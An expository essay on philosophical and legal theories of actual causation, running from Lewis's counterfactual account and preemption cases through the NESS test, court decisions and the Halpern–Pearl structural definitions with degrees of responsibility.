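Lewis was willing to count events that delay an outcome as causes of it. The Australian outlaw Ned Kelly was wounded before his trial, and doctors treated him so that he would live to be hanged. Lewis called the doctors the hangman's accomplices and joint causes of the death Kelly actually died. It is easier to accept the doctors as causes, because they made the hanging possible, than to accept that the rain caused the fire it delayed. Lewis could say that we don't mention the Queen's failure to water the flowers because it isn't worth mentioning.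 That explanation works less well for the rain, which a fire investigator might well mention as the reason the fire came late.

### The boulder and the hiker

Since all these theories use chains, they imply that causation is transitive: if $c$ causes $d$ and $d$ causes $e$, then $c$ causes $e$. An example of Ned Hall's makes this hard to believe. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on unhurt. If the boulder had not fallen, he would not have ducked, and if he had not ducked, he would not have walked on. The theories therefore imply that the boulder's fall caused him to walk on, even though he would have walked on anyway if it had not fallen.

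In both the boulder case and the assassin case, the last event does not depend on the first, but a chain of dependence connects them. We want to count that chain as causation only in the assassin case. The but-for test gives the right answer only about the boulder, and Lewis's chain test gives the right answer only about A's shot.

Some apparent counterexamples have a simpler explanation. In Douglas Ehring's example, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby, yet the salts don't seem to have caused the ignition. Paul replies that the two steps involve different aspects of the flame. The salts caused its colour, but its contact with the material caused the ignition, so the steps don't form a causal chain. The contrasts discussed earlier give the same result, since the salts made the flame purple rather than yellow, while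 the ignition depended on there being a flame rather than none. This doesn't help with the hiker, because the boulder made him duck and that same action saved him.

Lewis listed many cases like the hiker's. In one, a dog bites off a right-handed bomber's right forefinger, so he sets off his bomb with his left hand. In another, someone leaves a bomb outside a man's door, and the man finds it and puts out the fuse. Lewis held that in all such cases the first event causes the last. Each case had two possible routes to the same result, and the first event determined which one was taken. The bite caused the bomber to use his left hand, which caused the explosion, so the bite caused the explosion.

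Lewis thought that people resist this conclusion partly because they confuse general causation with actual causation. Boulders generally stop hikers from walking on, and dog bites generally make it harder to set off bombs, but neither fact settles what happened on a particular occasion. People may also still expect a cause to make a difference to whether its effect occurs, although anyone who accepts preemption has already given that up. Lewis also said that historians trace chains of events and conclude that the first event caused the last. They could say little about distant causes if they had to know what would have happened centuries later without the first event.

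The argument from preemption is the best of these, but it gives us a reason to accept only some causes that made no difference, such as A's shot, not every event at the start of a chain. Historians don't count every such event as a cause either. A biographer of the hiker might say that the boulder caused him to duck, but probably not that it caused him to finish his walk.

Combining the chain rule with influence causes further trouble. Suppose Billy and Biff vote yes, Suzy votes no, and the machine keeps a tally. Suzy's vote influences the tally, and the tally influences the light, since the light would have stayed off if the tally had been low enough. By Lewis's definition, her "no" was therefore a cause of the light coming on, even though the light came on only because the other two voted yes.

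Lewis needed transitivity only to deal with early preemption, so he could drop transitivity if preemption had another solution. Structural models provide another solution, which is to remove Suzy's throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

### Dependence and production

Hall suggested that the trouble comes from treating two relations as one. The first is dependence, which the but-for test checks. The second is production. An event *produces* an outcome if it helps bring it about through a connected process. The two relations usually occur together, but each can occur without the other. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, because her rock flies through the air and hits the bottle, but the shattering does not depend on her throw.

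In double prevention, an effect depends on an event that did not produce it. For example, an escort pilot shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot down a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. The escort pilot prevented something that would have prevented the bombing, so the target would have survived if he had missed. But nothing travels from his shot to the target, and he may have been miles away from it.

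Double prevention also shows why one theory cannot easily cover both dependence and production. Suppose that dependence is always enough for causation, and that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. By the first principle, the escort pilot's shot caused the bombing. Now suppose the same events took place, but the enemy fighter was about to receive a radio order to turn back. The bombing no longer depends on the shot, but by the second principle the shot must still be a cause, since the events from the shot to the bombing are the same. The pilot would then be a cause of the bombing because he stopped an attack that was never going to happen. Hall concluded that the first principle is true of dependence and the second of production.

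The distinction between production and dependence explains much of the pattern in Lewis's repairs. Quasi-dependence described production well, so it worked for the rocks and failed for double prevention. In the hiker case, ducking prevented a collision that would have ended the walk, so the rest of the walk depended on the ducking but wasn't produced by it. Production is transitive but dependence isn't, so we have no reason to conclude that the boulder caused him to walk on.

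Production still needs a definition, however. Some philosophers define it as the transfer of energy or another conserved physical quantity. Collins and colleagues doubt that this would explain much outside physics. When Suzy kisses Billy and he blushes, we learn little about why he blushed by tracing the energy. Trumping also remains a difficulty, because the sergeant's order reaches the soldiers through a process as complete as the major's. Hall's distinction is more convincing as a diagnosis than as a finished theory, but it explains why people can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about what the cause was.

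### In defence of simple dependence

A few philosophers think that the but-for test gives the right answer in cases of preemption. In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, Northcott (2021) argues that philosophers have relied on an unrepresentative set of examples. He asked people to rate five cases of preemption on a scale from 1 (strongly agree that the event was a cause) to 7 (strongly disagree). Each sample had around 40 people, and every average differed significantly from the neutral score of 4.

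| What happened first | What would have happened otherwise | Claim people judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meteorite shatters a window | A second meteorite shatters it just afterwards | The first meteorite caused the window to shatter | 2.24 |
| A hotel guest returns a drink coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest | The receptionist gives the new guest another coupon | Returning the coupon enabled the new guest to get a free drink | 5.59 |
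| A fielder catches a ball that was heading towards the moon | The ball falls to the ground | The catch prevented the ball from reaching the moon | 5.80 |
| A small country attacks a large one that is preparing to invade | The large country invades | The attack caused the war | 5.02 |
| Thunder ends a football match, and the player who is far ahead wins | He soon wins anyway | The worsening weather caused his victory | 4.62 |

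The pattern of dependence is the same each time, but people accepted the first claim and rejected the other four. Northcott concludes that some of these judgements must be mistaken, and he thinks it is the one about the meteorite. Since outcomes rarely have backup causes, we may have learned to call something a cause whenever it would normally have made a difference. On his view, the impression that the first meteorite broke the window is like an optical illusion, which can persist even when we know better. In the other cases, we can tell from the wording that the outcome was inevitable, and the illusion disappears.

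He has good reason to want to keep the simple theory. Controlled experiments test for the differences that a cause makes, and we learn from those differences what we can change by intervening. The elaborate definitions that philosophers have designed to handle preemption have little connection with scientific practice.

But the survey doesn't show which judgements are illusions, as Northcott concedes, and his choice depends on his wider case for the simple theory. The examples also differ in ways that could matter. Saying that a fielder prevented a ball from reaching the moon sounds odd when no batter could have hit it there, while the coupon claim concerns "enabling", which may suggest that the new guest would otherwise have had to pay. Usefulness isn't decisive either. Dependence gives the right answer if we want to know whether stopping Suzy would have saved the bottle (it wouldn't), but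 that answer doesn't help if we want to know whose rock broke it.

The problem with Northcott's view is clearest when someone is to blame. If two vandals throw bricks at a window and the first brick breaks it just before the second would have, he has to say that the first brick did not cause the break. He replies that moral responsibility also depends on things like intentions and risk, so it need not match causation exactly. This may explain why we can still blame the first vandal, but it is very hard to believe that his brick did not break the window.

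Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, defends the simple theory only for some cases. He distinguishes *default* events, which happen when nothing interferes, from *deviant* ones, which need something to bring them about. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and a second assassin would have poisoned it if the first had done nothing. Doing nothing is the default, but here it would have led to a deviant event, the second assassin's poisoning. When defaults don't lead to deviant events in this way, Hitchcock argues, people's causal judgements closely follow dependence. This explains why the but-for test usually works, but cases like that of the two assassins need another test.

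Lewis could set overdetermination aside, because his policy was to set aside cases where we have no firm judgements. We might call each hunter's shot a cause, or say that neither shot was a cause but the two together were. The combination passes the but-for test, since the man would have lived if neither hunter had fired.

A philosopher analysing a concept can fairly set the case aside, but a judge cannot when the dead man's family sues. If the court applies the but-for test to each hunter separately, each can escape liability by showing that the other's shot would have killed the man anyway. The family then recovers nothing, although it could have recovered if only one hunter had shot him. Legal theorists therefore developed the NESS test, under which a shot counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the death.

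## Necessary elements of sufficient sets: the NESS test in law

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and each hunter's shot was such an element. One bullet was enough to kill the man, given that he was alive, stood in its path and had no surgeon within reach. Without that bullet, those conditions would not have killed him. The other bullet doesn't affect this result because it isn't in the set. The but-for test removes an event from the whole situation, including any backups, while the NESS test removes it from a smaller set that leaves the backups out.

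### From INUS to NESS

The idea behind the NESS test predates its name. According to G'sell's *Causation, Counterfactuals and Probabilities in Philosophy and Legal Thinking* (2016), John Stuart Mill held that the cause of an event, strictly speaking, is the whole set of conditions that together bring it about, including negative ones such as the absence of rain. Anything we ordinarily call a cause is then only one of these conditions.

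In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie defined an INUS condition as an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. His example was a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit was insufficient alone, since a fire also needs oxygen and something to burn. It was a necessary part of this set of conditions, because the others would not have started a fire without it. The whole set was sufficient for the fire but unnecessary, since a dropped cigarette could have burned the house down instead.

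The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had developed a similar idea for lawyers in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They wanted to match common sense, so they excluded some conditions that would otherwise have counted. For example, they would not apply the test to a person's reasons for acting, and at first they excluded a driver's speed if it merely brought him to the wrong place at the wrong moment. The American law professor Richard Wright, who proposed the NESS test in 1985 and defended it in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), dropped these exclusions because he wanted a test of cause in fact that was free of judgements about responsibility. His test can therefore apply to a person's reasons for refusing a loan, and presumably to a model's.

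As a procedure, the test has four steps:

1. List the conditions that actually held before the outcome.
2. Find a set of them that was sufficient for the outcome.
3. Remove the candidate cause from that set.
4. Check whether the remaining conditions are still sufficient. If they aren't, the candidate was a cause.

If the remaining conditions are still sufficient, we try another set, and the candidate fails only if it is not necessary to any sufficient set. When there is only one sufficient set and no backup, the NESS test gives the same answer as the but-for test. Checking whether a set is sufficient without the candidate keeps out irrelevant details. If a woman with a pink ribbon in her hair starts a fire, we can add the ribbon to a sufficient set, but the set is still sufficient without it.

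### Fires, sewage and poison

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. As Kohn explains in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, the other fire would have done all the damage anyway, but the court still treated the railway as a cause. Two large fires also merged in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927). Wright considers *Kingston* the clearer example, because the plaintiff in *Anderson* never had to prove that the railway's fire was big enough to destroy the property on its own.

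To apply the test to *Kingston*, we put one fire in a set with oxygen, fuel along its route, the lack of a downpour and a house still standing when the fire arrives. This set is sufficient for the destruction of the house, but would not be without the fire. We can build a matching set for the other fire, so both were causes. If one fire had arrived first and burned the house down, the other would not have been a cause, because its set would have lacked a standing house.

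Sometimes no single contribution is necessary or sufficient for a harm. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek, and the smell made a downstream property useless. Each discharge was too small to do any harm alone. The court held that no single mill owner had caused the injury, but that all of them together had.

The NESS test resolves this apparent contradiction. Suppose fifteen equal discharges would have been enough. Any one mill's discharge forms a sufficient set with fourteen others, and those fourteen alone are not sufficient, so every mill owner was a cause. The same reasoning applies when Billy, Suzy and Biff all vote "yes" and two votes would have turned on the light. Each vote belongs to a sufficient pair, so the third vote no longer stops the other two from being causes.

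The test also separates a successful killer from a preempted one. In Wright's example, Bob puts a deadly poison in Mary's tea, but Dave shoots her dead before she drinks it. All the conditions for death by shooting occurred, but one condition for death by poisoning, Mary's drinking the tea, did not. Bob's act was therefore not a cause of her death, even if the poison would have killed her at the same moment as the bullet. Lewis's early theory needed chains of dependence to handle preemption, and others tried fragile events, but the NESS test requires only that we check whether each process ran to completion.

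### How small can a cause be?

Now suppose there are only two polluters. One makes fifteen discharges, which is enough to ruin the property, and the other makes eleven, which isn't. The smaller polluter seems to fail the test, because the larger polluter's fifteen discharges are sufficient without his. Wright avoids this result by describing the larger contribution less fully, as *at least four* discharges, which is still true. Four and eleven make fifteen, so the smaller polluter's discharges are necessary for the sufficiency of a set that contains this fact.

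Wright denies that this is a verbal trick, because the larger polluter really did make at least four discharges. He accepts that a cause may be arbitrarily small. This is reasonable for eleven discharges out of twenty-six, but by the same method a single cupful of sewage counts as a cause if it adds to the smell. A defender of the test can reply that the cupful did contribute and that courts can disregard it on other legal grounds.

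Loose descriptions can also make the test count conditions that contributed nothing. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, give a logical example. Let $N$ be everything that was sufficient for a fire, and suppose that a man was wearing a blue shirt at the time. The statement "either he was not wearing a blue shirt, or $N$" is true, because $N$ is true. This statement alone doesn't imply a fire, but together with the fact that he was wearing the shirt, it implies $N$ and therefore a fire. The man's wearing the shirt is then a necessary element of a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress repair the definition by requiring that the other members of the set contain no part that is sufficient by itself, which rules out the statement about $N$.

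This repair doesn't deal with every case. Suppose again that Suzy votes yes, Billy and Biff vote no, and two matching votes turn on the light. Three votes on a yes-or-no question always include a matching pair, but two votes may not. So the facts that Suzy voted, Billy voted and Biff voted form a sufficient set for the light, and Suzy's having voted is a necessary element of it, although the light came on because of the other two votes. We can correctly reply that the machine responds to matching pairs and Suzy's vote wasn't in one, but only because we already know how the machine works.

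The test also admits a huge number of omissions. Suppose two trains collide because a switchman fails to pull a switch. Any set of conditions that guaranteed the collision must include the fact that nobody was supervising him, so Bill Gates's failure to supervise him passes the test. This is the problem of the Queen and the flowers again. Fumerton and Kress don't think it is serious, since it would be foolish to expect cause in fact to narrow the list of causes very much. Courts consider only wrongful conduct, then use proximate cause to narrow the list further.

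### Is the test circular?

A more serious difficulty concerns the meaning of "sufficient". Fumerton and Kress call a condition *lawfully* sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows from the condition together with the laws of nature. This relation can hold from effect to cause as well as from cause to effect. We can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't cause the flagpole to be that tall. If the NESS test required only lawful sufficiency, effects could pass it as causes of their own causes.

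It would also count preempted causes as causes again. In a case Wright had discussed, a bridge collapses and blocks a river, so a ship cannot reach port. Another bridge, further upriver, has also collapsed. Wright held that the upriver bridge did not cause the delay, because the ship never got that far. Fumerton and Kress reply that the upriver bridge does belong to a sufficient set. It blocked the only channel and the ship was below it, which entails that the ship could not reach port, whether or not the ship ever got to that bridge.

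Wright can exclude the upriver bridge by requiring the set to be *causally* sufficient, but then he is using causation to define causation. In a footnote to his 2001 article, Wright thanks Fumerton and Kress and says that he always had a causal notion in mind. On his account, causal laws run from conditions to consequences, not the reverse, and every step in the relevant law must actually have occurred.

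This deals with the flagpole and the bridge, but it means accepting the charge of circularity. How much that matters depends on what the test is for. A philosopher who wants to know what causation is learns little from an answer that contains the word "causally". The circularity matters less to a court, which already knows that fires burn houses and that poison has to enter the body, and which uses the test to apply this general knowledge to a particular dispute. Fumerton and Kress themselves allow that a version based on causal sufficiency could still be valuable.

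The test is much less useful when the general knowledge is missing. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, which West discusses in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, several employers had exposed a man to asbestos and he developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Scientists could not tell which exposure had started the disease, or rule out that a single fibre had done so. Every employer may have contributed if the disease builds up with each exposure, but only one did if a single fibre starts it and later exposure adds nothing. The NESS test cannot show which of these is true. The House of Lords relaxed the usual requirement and held the employers liable because each had materially increased the risk.

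The loan model presents a similar difficulty. If we know that it refuses anyone with a low income and anyone with a recent bankruptcy, we can write down two sufficient sets and conclude that both factors caused the refusal, as long as neither rule stopped the other from operating. But nobody programmed a language model with such rules, so we would have to find the sufficient sets by experiment.

### Stapleton's targeted but-for test

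The legal scholar Jane Stapleton proposed a test that looks more like an experiment. We start with all the factors that were present and imagine removing some of them, one at a time. The factor we are investigating played a part if we can reach a stage where the outcome might still have occurred with that factor present, but would not have occurred once we removed it too. To test one hunter's shot, we first remove the other hunter's shot, and the victim still dies. We then remove the shot we are testing as well, and the victim lives, so that shot was a cause.

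Wright at first hoped that this was the simple version of his own test he had been looking for, but decided that it fails in cases of preemption. If we remove Dave's shot, Mary drinks the tea and dies. If we then remove the poison, she lives. The poison therefore passes the test, although it never entered her body. Stapleton added a rule against removing any factor that completely preempted the effect of the factor under investigation. Wright objects that we can apply this rule only if we already know that the factor under investigation was preempted.

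This is a fair objection, but a similar one applies to Wright, who has to know that death by poisoning requires someone to drink the poison. The advantage of his test is that we know to look for a missing step between the act and the harm. He also complains that Stapleton's test doesn't count the smaller of two fires as a cause when only the larger could have burned the house down alone. That complaint is less convincing, because if Wright may describe the larger fire as "at least so big", Stapleton should be allowed to imagine that fire smaller.

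Stapleton's procedure is easy to carry out on the loan model. We delete the bankruptcy, and the model still refuses the applicant. We then raise the income too, and the model approves the loan, so the low income passes her test. However, we would get the same two results if the model had refused the original application because of the bankruptcy alone, without the income having any effect. We therefore cannot tell from these results whether the low income was a cause or a preempted backup.

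### Substantial factors and the Restatements

American courts have mostly dealt with these cases in other ways. West found no sign that they expressly use the NESS test, though it is prominent among academics. Wright agrees that jurors could not be expected to apply it in full. His proposed jury instructions begin with the but-for test. If the conduct fails it, jurors consider whether the conduct was sufficient independently of any competing cause, and finally whether it was part of a completed causal story, "no matter how minimal".

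The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and academics, publishes influential summaries of the common law called Restatements. Its first two Restatements of tort law used the phrase "substantial factor". The phrase gives an acceptable answer about two large fires, but it doesn't specify what makes a factor substantial. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore calls the formula circular and vague, and suggests that it avoids wrong answers mainly by leaving people to their intuitions. Wright mainly objects that it combines the question of whether the conduct contributed to the harm with the question of whether the defendant should be responsible for it.

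The Second Restatement also had a more definite rule for two "actively operating" forces, each sufficient for the harm. Wright describes a case in which the rule's wording gives the wrong result. A chain could hold 200 pounds until Bob let a link rust, and now it can hold only 150. Carol, who doesn't know about the rust, hangs 220 pounds from the chain, and it breaks at the rusty link. Either fault would have been enough to break it. But a rusty link isn't an actively operating force, so the rule would count neither Bob's neglect nor Carol's overloading as a cause.

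The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* abandoned the phrase. Section 26 makes the but-for test the standard. Section 27 adds that if there are several acts, and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each is a factual cause. This rule covers the two merging fires and excludes a fire that arrives too late. Taken literally, however, it would also count Bob's poison as a cause if the poison would have killed Mary at the moment she was shot, a case the NESS test handles better.

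Garmisa (2021) reports that the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, persuaded by the Third Restatement, returned to the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. Courts have rarely applied Section 27. Kohn suggests that modern forensic methods rarely show two causes to be simultaneous, but thinks that infectious disease could revive the rule. She imagines a woman who catches COVID-19 at lunch with two infected colleagues, only one of whom knew of her own infection. If exposure to either colleague would have been enough to infect the woman, the colleague who knew would escape liability under the but-for test.

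Scholars still disagree about liability when the other sufficient cause was innocent. When Kohn was writing, the American Law Institute was debating whether to bar recovery in such cases, since the harm would have occurred without any wrongdoing. Moore finds that defendants are almost always liable even if the other cause was a natural event. Wright says that courts generally excuse a defendant who proves that an independent, innocent condition would have produced the same injury. Moore and Wright may disagree about how to read the decisions, but Wright holds that such a defendant did cause the injury and that courts excuse him for reasons related to damages.

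### A parked truck and a pandemic

The High Court of Australia took a less formal approach in *March v Stramare* (1991). A truck was parked at night along the centre line of a six-lane road in Adelaide, with its hazard lights on, while its driver unloaded goods. March, who was drunk and speeding, drove into the back of it. The High Court held that both sides' negligence had caused his injuries. It restored the trial judge's decision, which had put 70 percent of the responsibility on March.

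Most of the judges also said that the but-for test should not be the only test of causation, and that courts should use common sense and value judgements as well. One of them, Justice Deane, pointed out that having a head is necessary for decapitation but isn't a cause of it. Justice McHugh disagreed, and wanted to keep the but-for test as the only test of causation and use policy openly to decide how far liability should extend. His view fits the facts of the case well. The accident would not have happened without the parked truck, and presumably would not have happened if March had been sober, so both sides' conduct passed the but-for test and the difficult question was how to divide responsibility.

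The but-for test failed more clearly in the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Many businesses were insured against losses from any occurrence of a notifiable disease within a set distance of their premises, typically 25 miles. The government's COVID-19 restrictions then interrupted their business. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions because of cases elsewhere in the country, so the local cases had made no difference.

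The court rejected this argument. It held that every case of COVID-19 that had occurred by the date of a restriction was an equally effective cause of that restriction, and that one case within the specified distance was enough. The judges described a group of people pushing a bus over a cliff when fewer could have done it, to show that a cause need not be necessary or sufficient by itself. No individual's push was necessary, but it would be absurd to say that nobody caused the bus to fall.

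The bus example has the same structure as *Warren v. Parkhurst*, with people instead of mills, and the NESS test gives the same answer. The court also rejected the insurers' suggestion that it weigh all the cases outside the area against the few inside, so it was willing to count very small contributions. But it was deciding what causal connection these insurance policies required. A court might hesitate to make someone pay for all of a flood's damage because they had added one bucket of water.

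### Acts and omissions

Moore's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the results of Anglo-American decisions depend heavily on whether the defendant did something, failed to do something, or stopped someone else from preventing the harm. For omissions, the table assumes the defendant had a legal duty to act.

| How the causes combine | Acts | Omissions | Double preventions |
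|---|---|---|---|
| Each was necessary, and together they were enough | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Each was enough without the others | Liable | Usually not liable | Usually not liable |
| One preempted another | Only the preempting act leads to liability | Impossible, according to Moore | Only the preempting act leads to liability |

Courts also impose liability for each of three acts when any two would have been enough to cause the harm. They are inconsistent about small contributions to a harm that a larger one was sufficient to cause, such as a minor stab wound inflicted at the same time as a fatal one. The NESS test agrees with most of the courts' decisions about acts, including the distinction between preempting and preempted causes. This agreement is good evidence that the test captures something judges already recognise, even if they never mention it.

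The NESS test is harder to reconcile with court decisions about omissions. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a company rented out a car with bad brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. Either failure seems sufficient for the collision, so the case resembles that of two merging fires. Yet the court held that the company's failure was not a cause. Wright thinks such decisions reflect a common understanding that a missing safeguard has no effect if nobody would have tried to use it.

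In terms of the NESS test, we could say that bad brakes cause a collision only if someone presses the pedal, just as poisoned tea kills only if someone drinks it. But we could equally say that failing to press the pedal causes a collision only if the brakes work, which would clear the driver too. Neither failure would then be a cause of the pedestrian being hit. To avoid this, we need a reason to include pressing the pedal in the causal account of the brakes but leave working brakes out of the account of the driver. The NESS test doesn't supply one, since it applies only after we have decided what each account contains.

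## Definitions of actual cause in structural models

The verdict on the rented car depended on whether the causal account of the bad brakes included someone pressing the pedal, and the NESS test left that open. Anyone who builds a structural model has to decide such things in advance and write them down. A structural model is a set of variables with an equation for each that says how its value is fixed by the others. The barometer needs only two lines. Let $P$ be 1 if the air pressure drops, $B$ be 1 if the barometer falls and $S$ be 1 if a storm comes:

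$$B = P$$
$$S = P$$

$P$ has no equation here because its value comes from outside the model. Modellers treat background conditions this way when they want to take them for granted.

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and never the reverse. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and leave the other equations alone. If we jam the barometer by setting $B = 0$, then $S$ still equals $P$ and the storm still comes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, observes that solving the altered equations gives something like Lewis's closest world. The replaced equation plays the role of his small miracle. The ban on backtracking also follows, because no equation runs from $B$ back to $P$.

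Structural definitions of causation use equations that already contain causal information, which may seem circular. Halpern replies that the equations only describe the effects of interventions, and that we use them with the definition to work out what caused what on one occasion. His reply won't satisfy a philosopher who wants to explain causation in non-causal terms. But we can often check an equation by intervening, which makes the equations easier to work with than Wright's notion of causal sufficiency.

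### Freezing what actually happened

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. Let $X$ be one or more variables with actual values $x$, and let $\varphi$ be the outcome. On the 2015 definition, $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if:

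1. $X$ really had the values $x$, and $\varphi$ really occurred.
2. There are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a set $W$ of other variables (possibly none), such that if we set $X$ to $x'$ and freeze $W$ at its actual values $w$, $\varphi$ does not occur.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets these conditions.

In symbols, the middle condition is

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi,$$

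where $M$ is the model, $u$ gives the values of the background variables, "$\models$" means that what follows is true there, and the square brackets contain the interventions. The frozen variables, their values and the alternative $x'$ together make up a *witness*.

When nothing is frozen, condition 2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is a cause. Condition 3 keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, "Suzy threw a rock and sneezed" would count as a cause of the broken bottle.

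Halpern defends freezing, which may look like a trick for getting the right answer about Suzy, by pointing out that we argue about her case from facts about what happened, namely that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, add that freezing has other uses. Suppose that gender affects a lender's decision both through salary and through the lender's prejudice about who repays. We can isolate the effect through salary by changing the gender while freezing the lender's view of the applicant's reliability.

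### The rocks, computed

Let $ST$ and $BT$ be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and $BS$ be 1 if the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock gets there first, so Billy's can hit only if hers doesn't. Writing $\wedge$ for "and", $\vee$ for "or" and $\neg$ for "not", the equations are

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH.$$

Both children throw. The table shows what happened and what follows from three interventions.

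| | $ST$ | $BT$ | $SH$ | $BH$ | $BS$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove Suzy's throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove Suzy's throw and freeze $BH$ at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove Billy's throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we remove only Suzy's throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters, so the but-for test fails. If we also hold $BH$ at its actual value of 0, the bottle does not shatter, so Suzy's throw meets condition 2. Her throw also meets condition 3 because it is a single event, and it is therefore a cause.

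Billy's throw has no such witness. If we remove it, $SH$ stays at 1 and the bottle shatters, whichever of $ST$, $SH$ and $BH$ we freeze at their actual values. His throw isn't part of a larger cause either. To save the bottle we have to stop Suzy's rock from hitting, and that is enough when $BH$ is frozen, so adding Billy's throw to the set would violate condition 3.

In the witness for Suzy, Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle, yet his rock doesn't hit it. This is odd, but we don't have to believe it could happen, because we freeze $BH$ only to shut off the backup. The oddity does become a problem, however, once we exclude witnesses for being far-fetched.

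*Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) extends the method from physical events to formal models of debate, in which some arguments attack others. An argument can support a conclusion while also keeping a backup defence of it inactive. If we reject only the argument, the backup becomes active and the conclusion stands. But if we also freeze the backup in its inactive state, the conclusion falls, which shows that the argument actually supported it.

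### The fire with two sufficient causes

Now suppose lightning strikes a dry forest ($L = 1$), an arsonist drops a match ($MD = 1$), and either would have burned the forest down:

$$FF = L \vee MD.$$

If we remove the lightning, the match still starts the fire. The only other variable we could freeze is $MD$, and freezing it at 1 doesn't prevent the fire. The lightning is therefore not a cause by itself, and neither is the match. If we remove both, there is no fire, so the pair meets condition 2. No smaller set does, so the pair is the cause and each member is only *part of a cause*. The same is true of the two hunters' shots.

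If the wood had been so damp that it took both the lightning and the match to light it, the equation would have been $FF = L \wedge MD$. Each would then pass the but-for test and be a cause by itself. Halpern thinks it may be an advantage that his definition distinguishes the two fires. Still, it is a little strange that the definition counts the lightning and the match *jointly* as the cause only when either would have been enough alone. He suggests that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under his definition. A court that used the definition would certainly have to hold people liable for being part of a cause.

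The earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions count the lightning and the match as separate causes. They allow us to set the variables in $W$ to values they didn't actually have, so we can suppose that nobody dropped a match, and the fire then depends on the lightning. But we can also suppose that Suzy didn't throw, and the shattering then depends on Billy's throw. The 2001 definition therefore adds a check. The outcome must still occur when the candidate cause has its actual value and the variables in $W$ have their supposed values, even if we return any of the variables outside $W$ to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this check because the bottle survives when he throws, Suzy doesn't, and we return $BH$ to 0.

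Halpern and Pearl tightened their 2001 definition in 2005 because of a case in which a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause because it would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. The 2005 version requires that, with the gun loaded, the prisoner still die even if we make only some of these imagined changes. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts. The 2015 definition gives the same answer without an extra check, since it never imagines B shooting.

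The imagined changes that the 2001 and 2005 definitions allow also lead to an absurd result in elections. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2, these definitions count only A's voters as causes of the victory. But if there was a third candidate, C, who got no votes, they count B's two supporters as causes too. We can imagine eight of A's voters switching to C, which leaves A with nine votes, C with eight and B with two. In this case, A and C would tie if one of B's voters also switched to C, so A's win depends on that voter staying with B. The 2015 definition avoids this result.

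The 2015 definition also gives the right answer about the voting machine, which is that Suzy's vote did not cause the light to turn on. Her lone yes passed both the NESS test and Lewis's influence test, although the other two votes turned on the light. The earlier definitions let us suppose that Billy voted yes, which makes Suzy's vote matter. The 2015 definition keeps Billy's vote as a no, so the light stays on however Suzy votes. Halpern discusses an equivalent example, due to Brad Weslake, of a lamp with three switches.

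### Degrees of responsibility

On the earlier definitions, everyone who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election is a cause of the victory, just as they would be in a 6–5 election. But an individual vote seems to matter much less in the landslide. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this with a *degree of responsibility*,

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of changes we have to make before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. In the 6–5 election, no changes are needed and each winning vote scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people have to switch sides before the result is 6–5, so each vote scores 1/6. In a 1001–0 election it would score 1/501. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0.

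According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), these scores agree qualitatively with the way people assign responsibility. However, they aren't shares of a total, so they don't have to add up to 1. The scores of the six winning votes in a 6–5 election add up to 6, and those of the eleven votes in the landslide add up to 11/6. Each of the twenty-six mills scores 1/12 if fifteen discharges would have been enough, but an equal division of the damages would give each mill 1/26.

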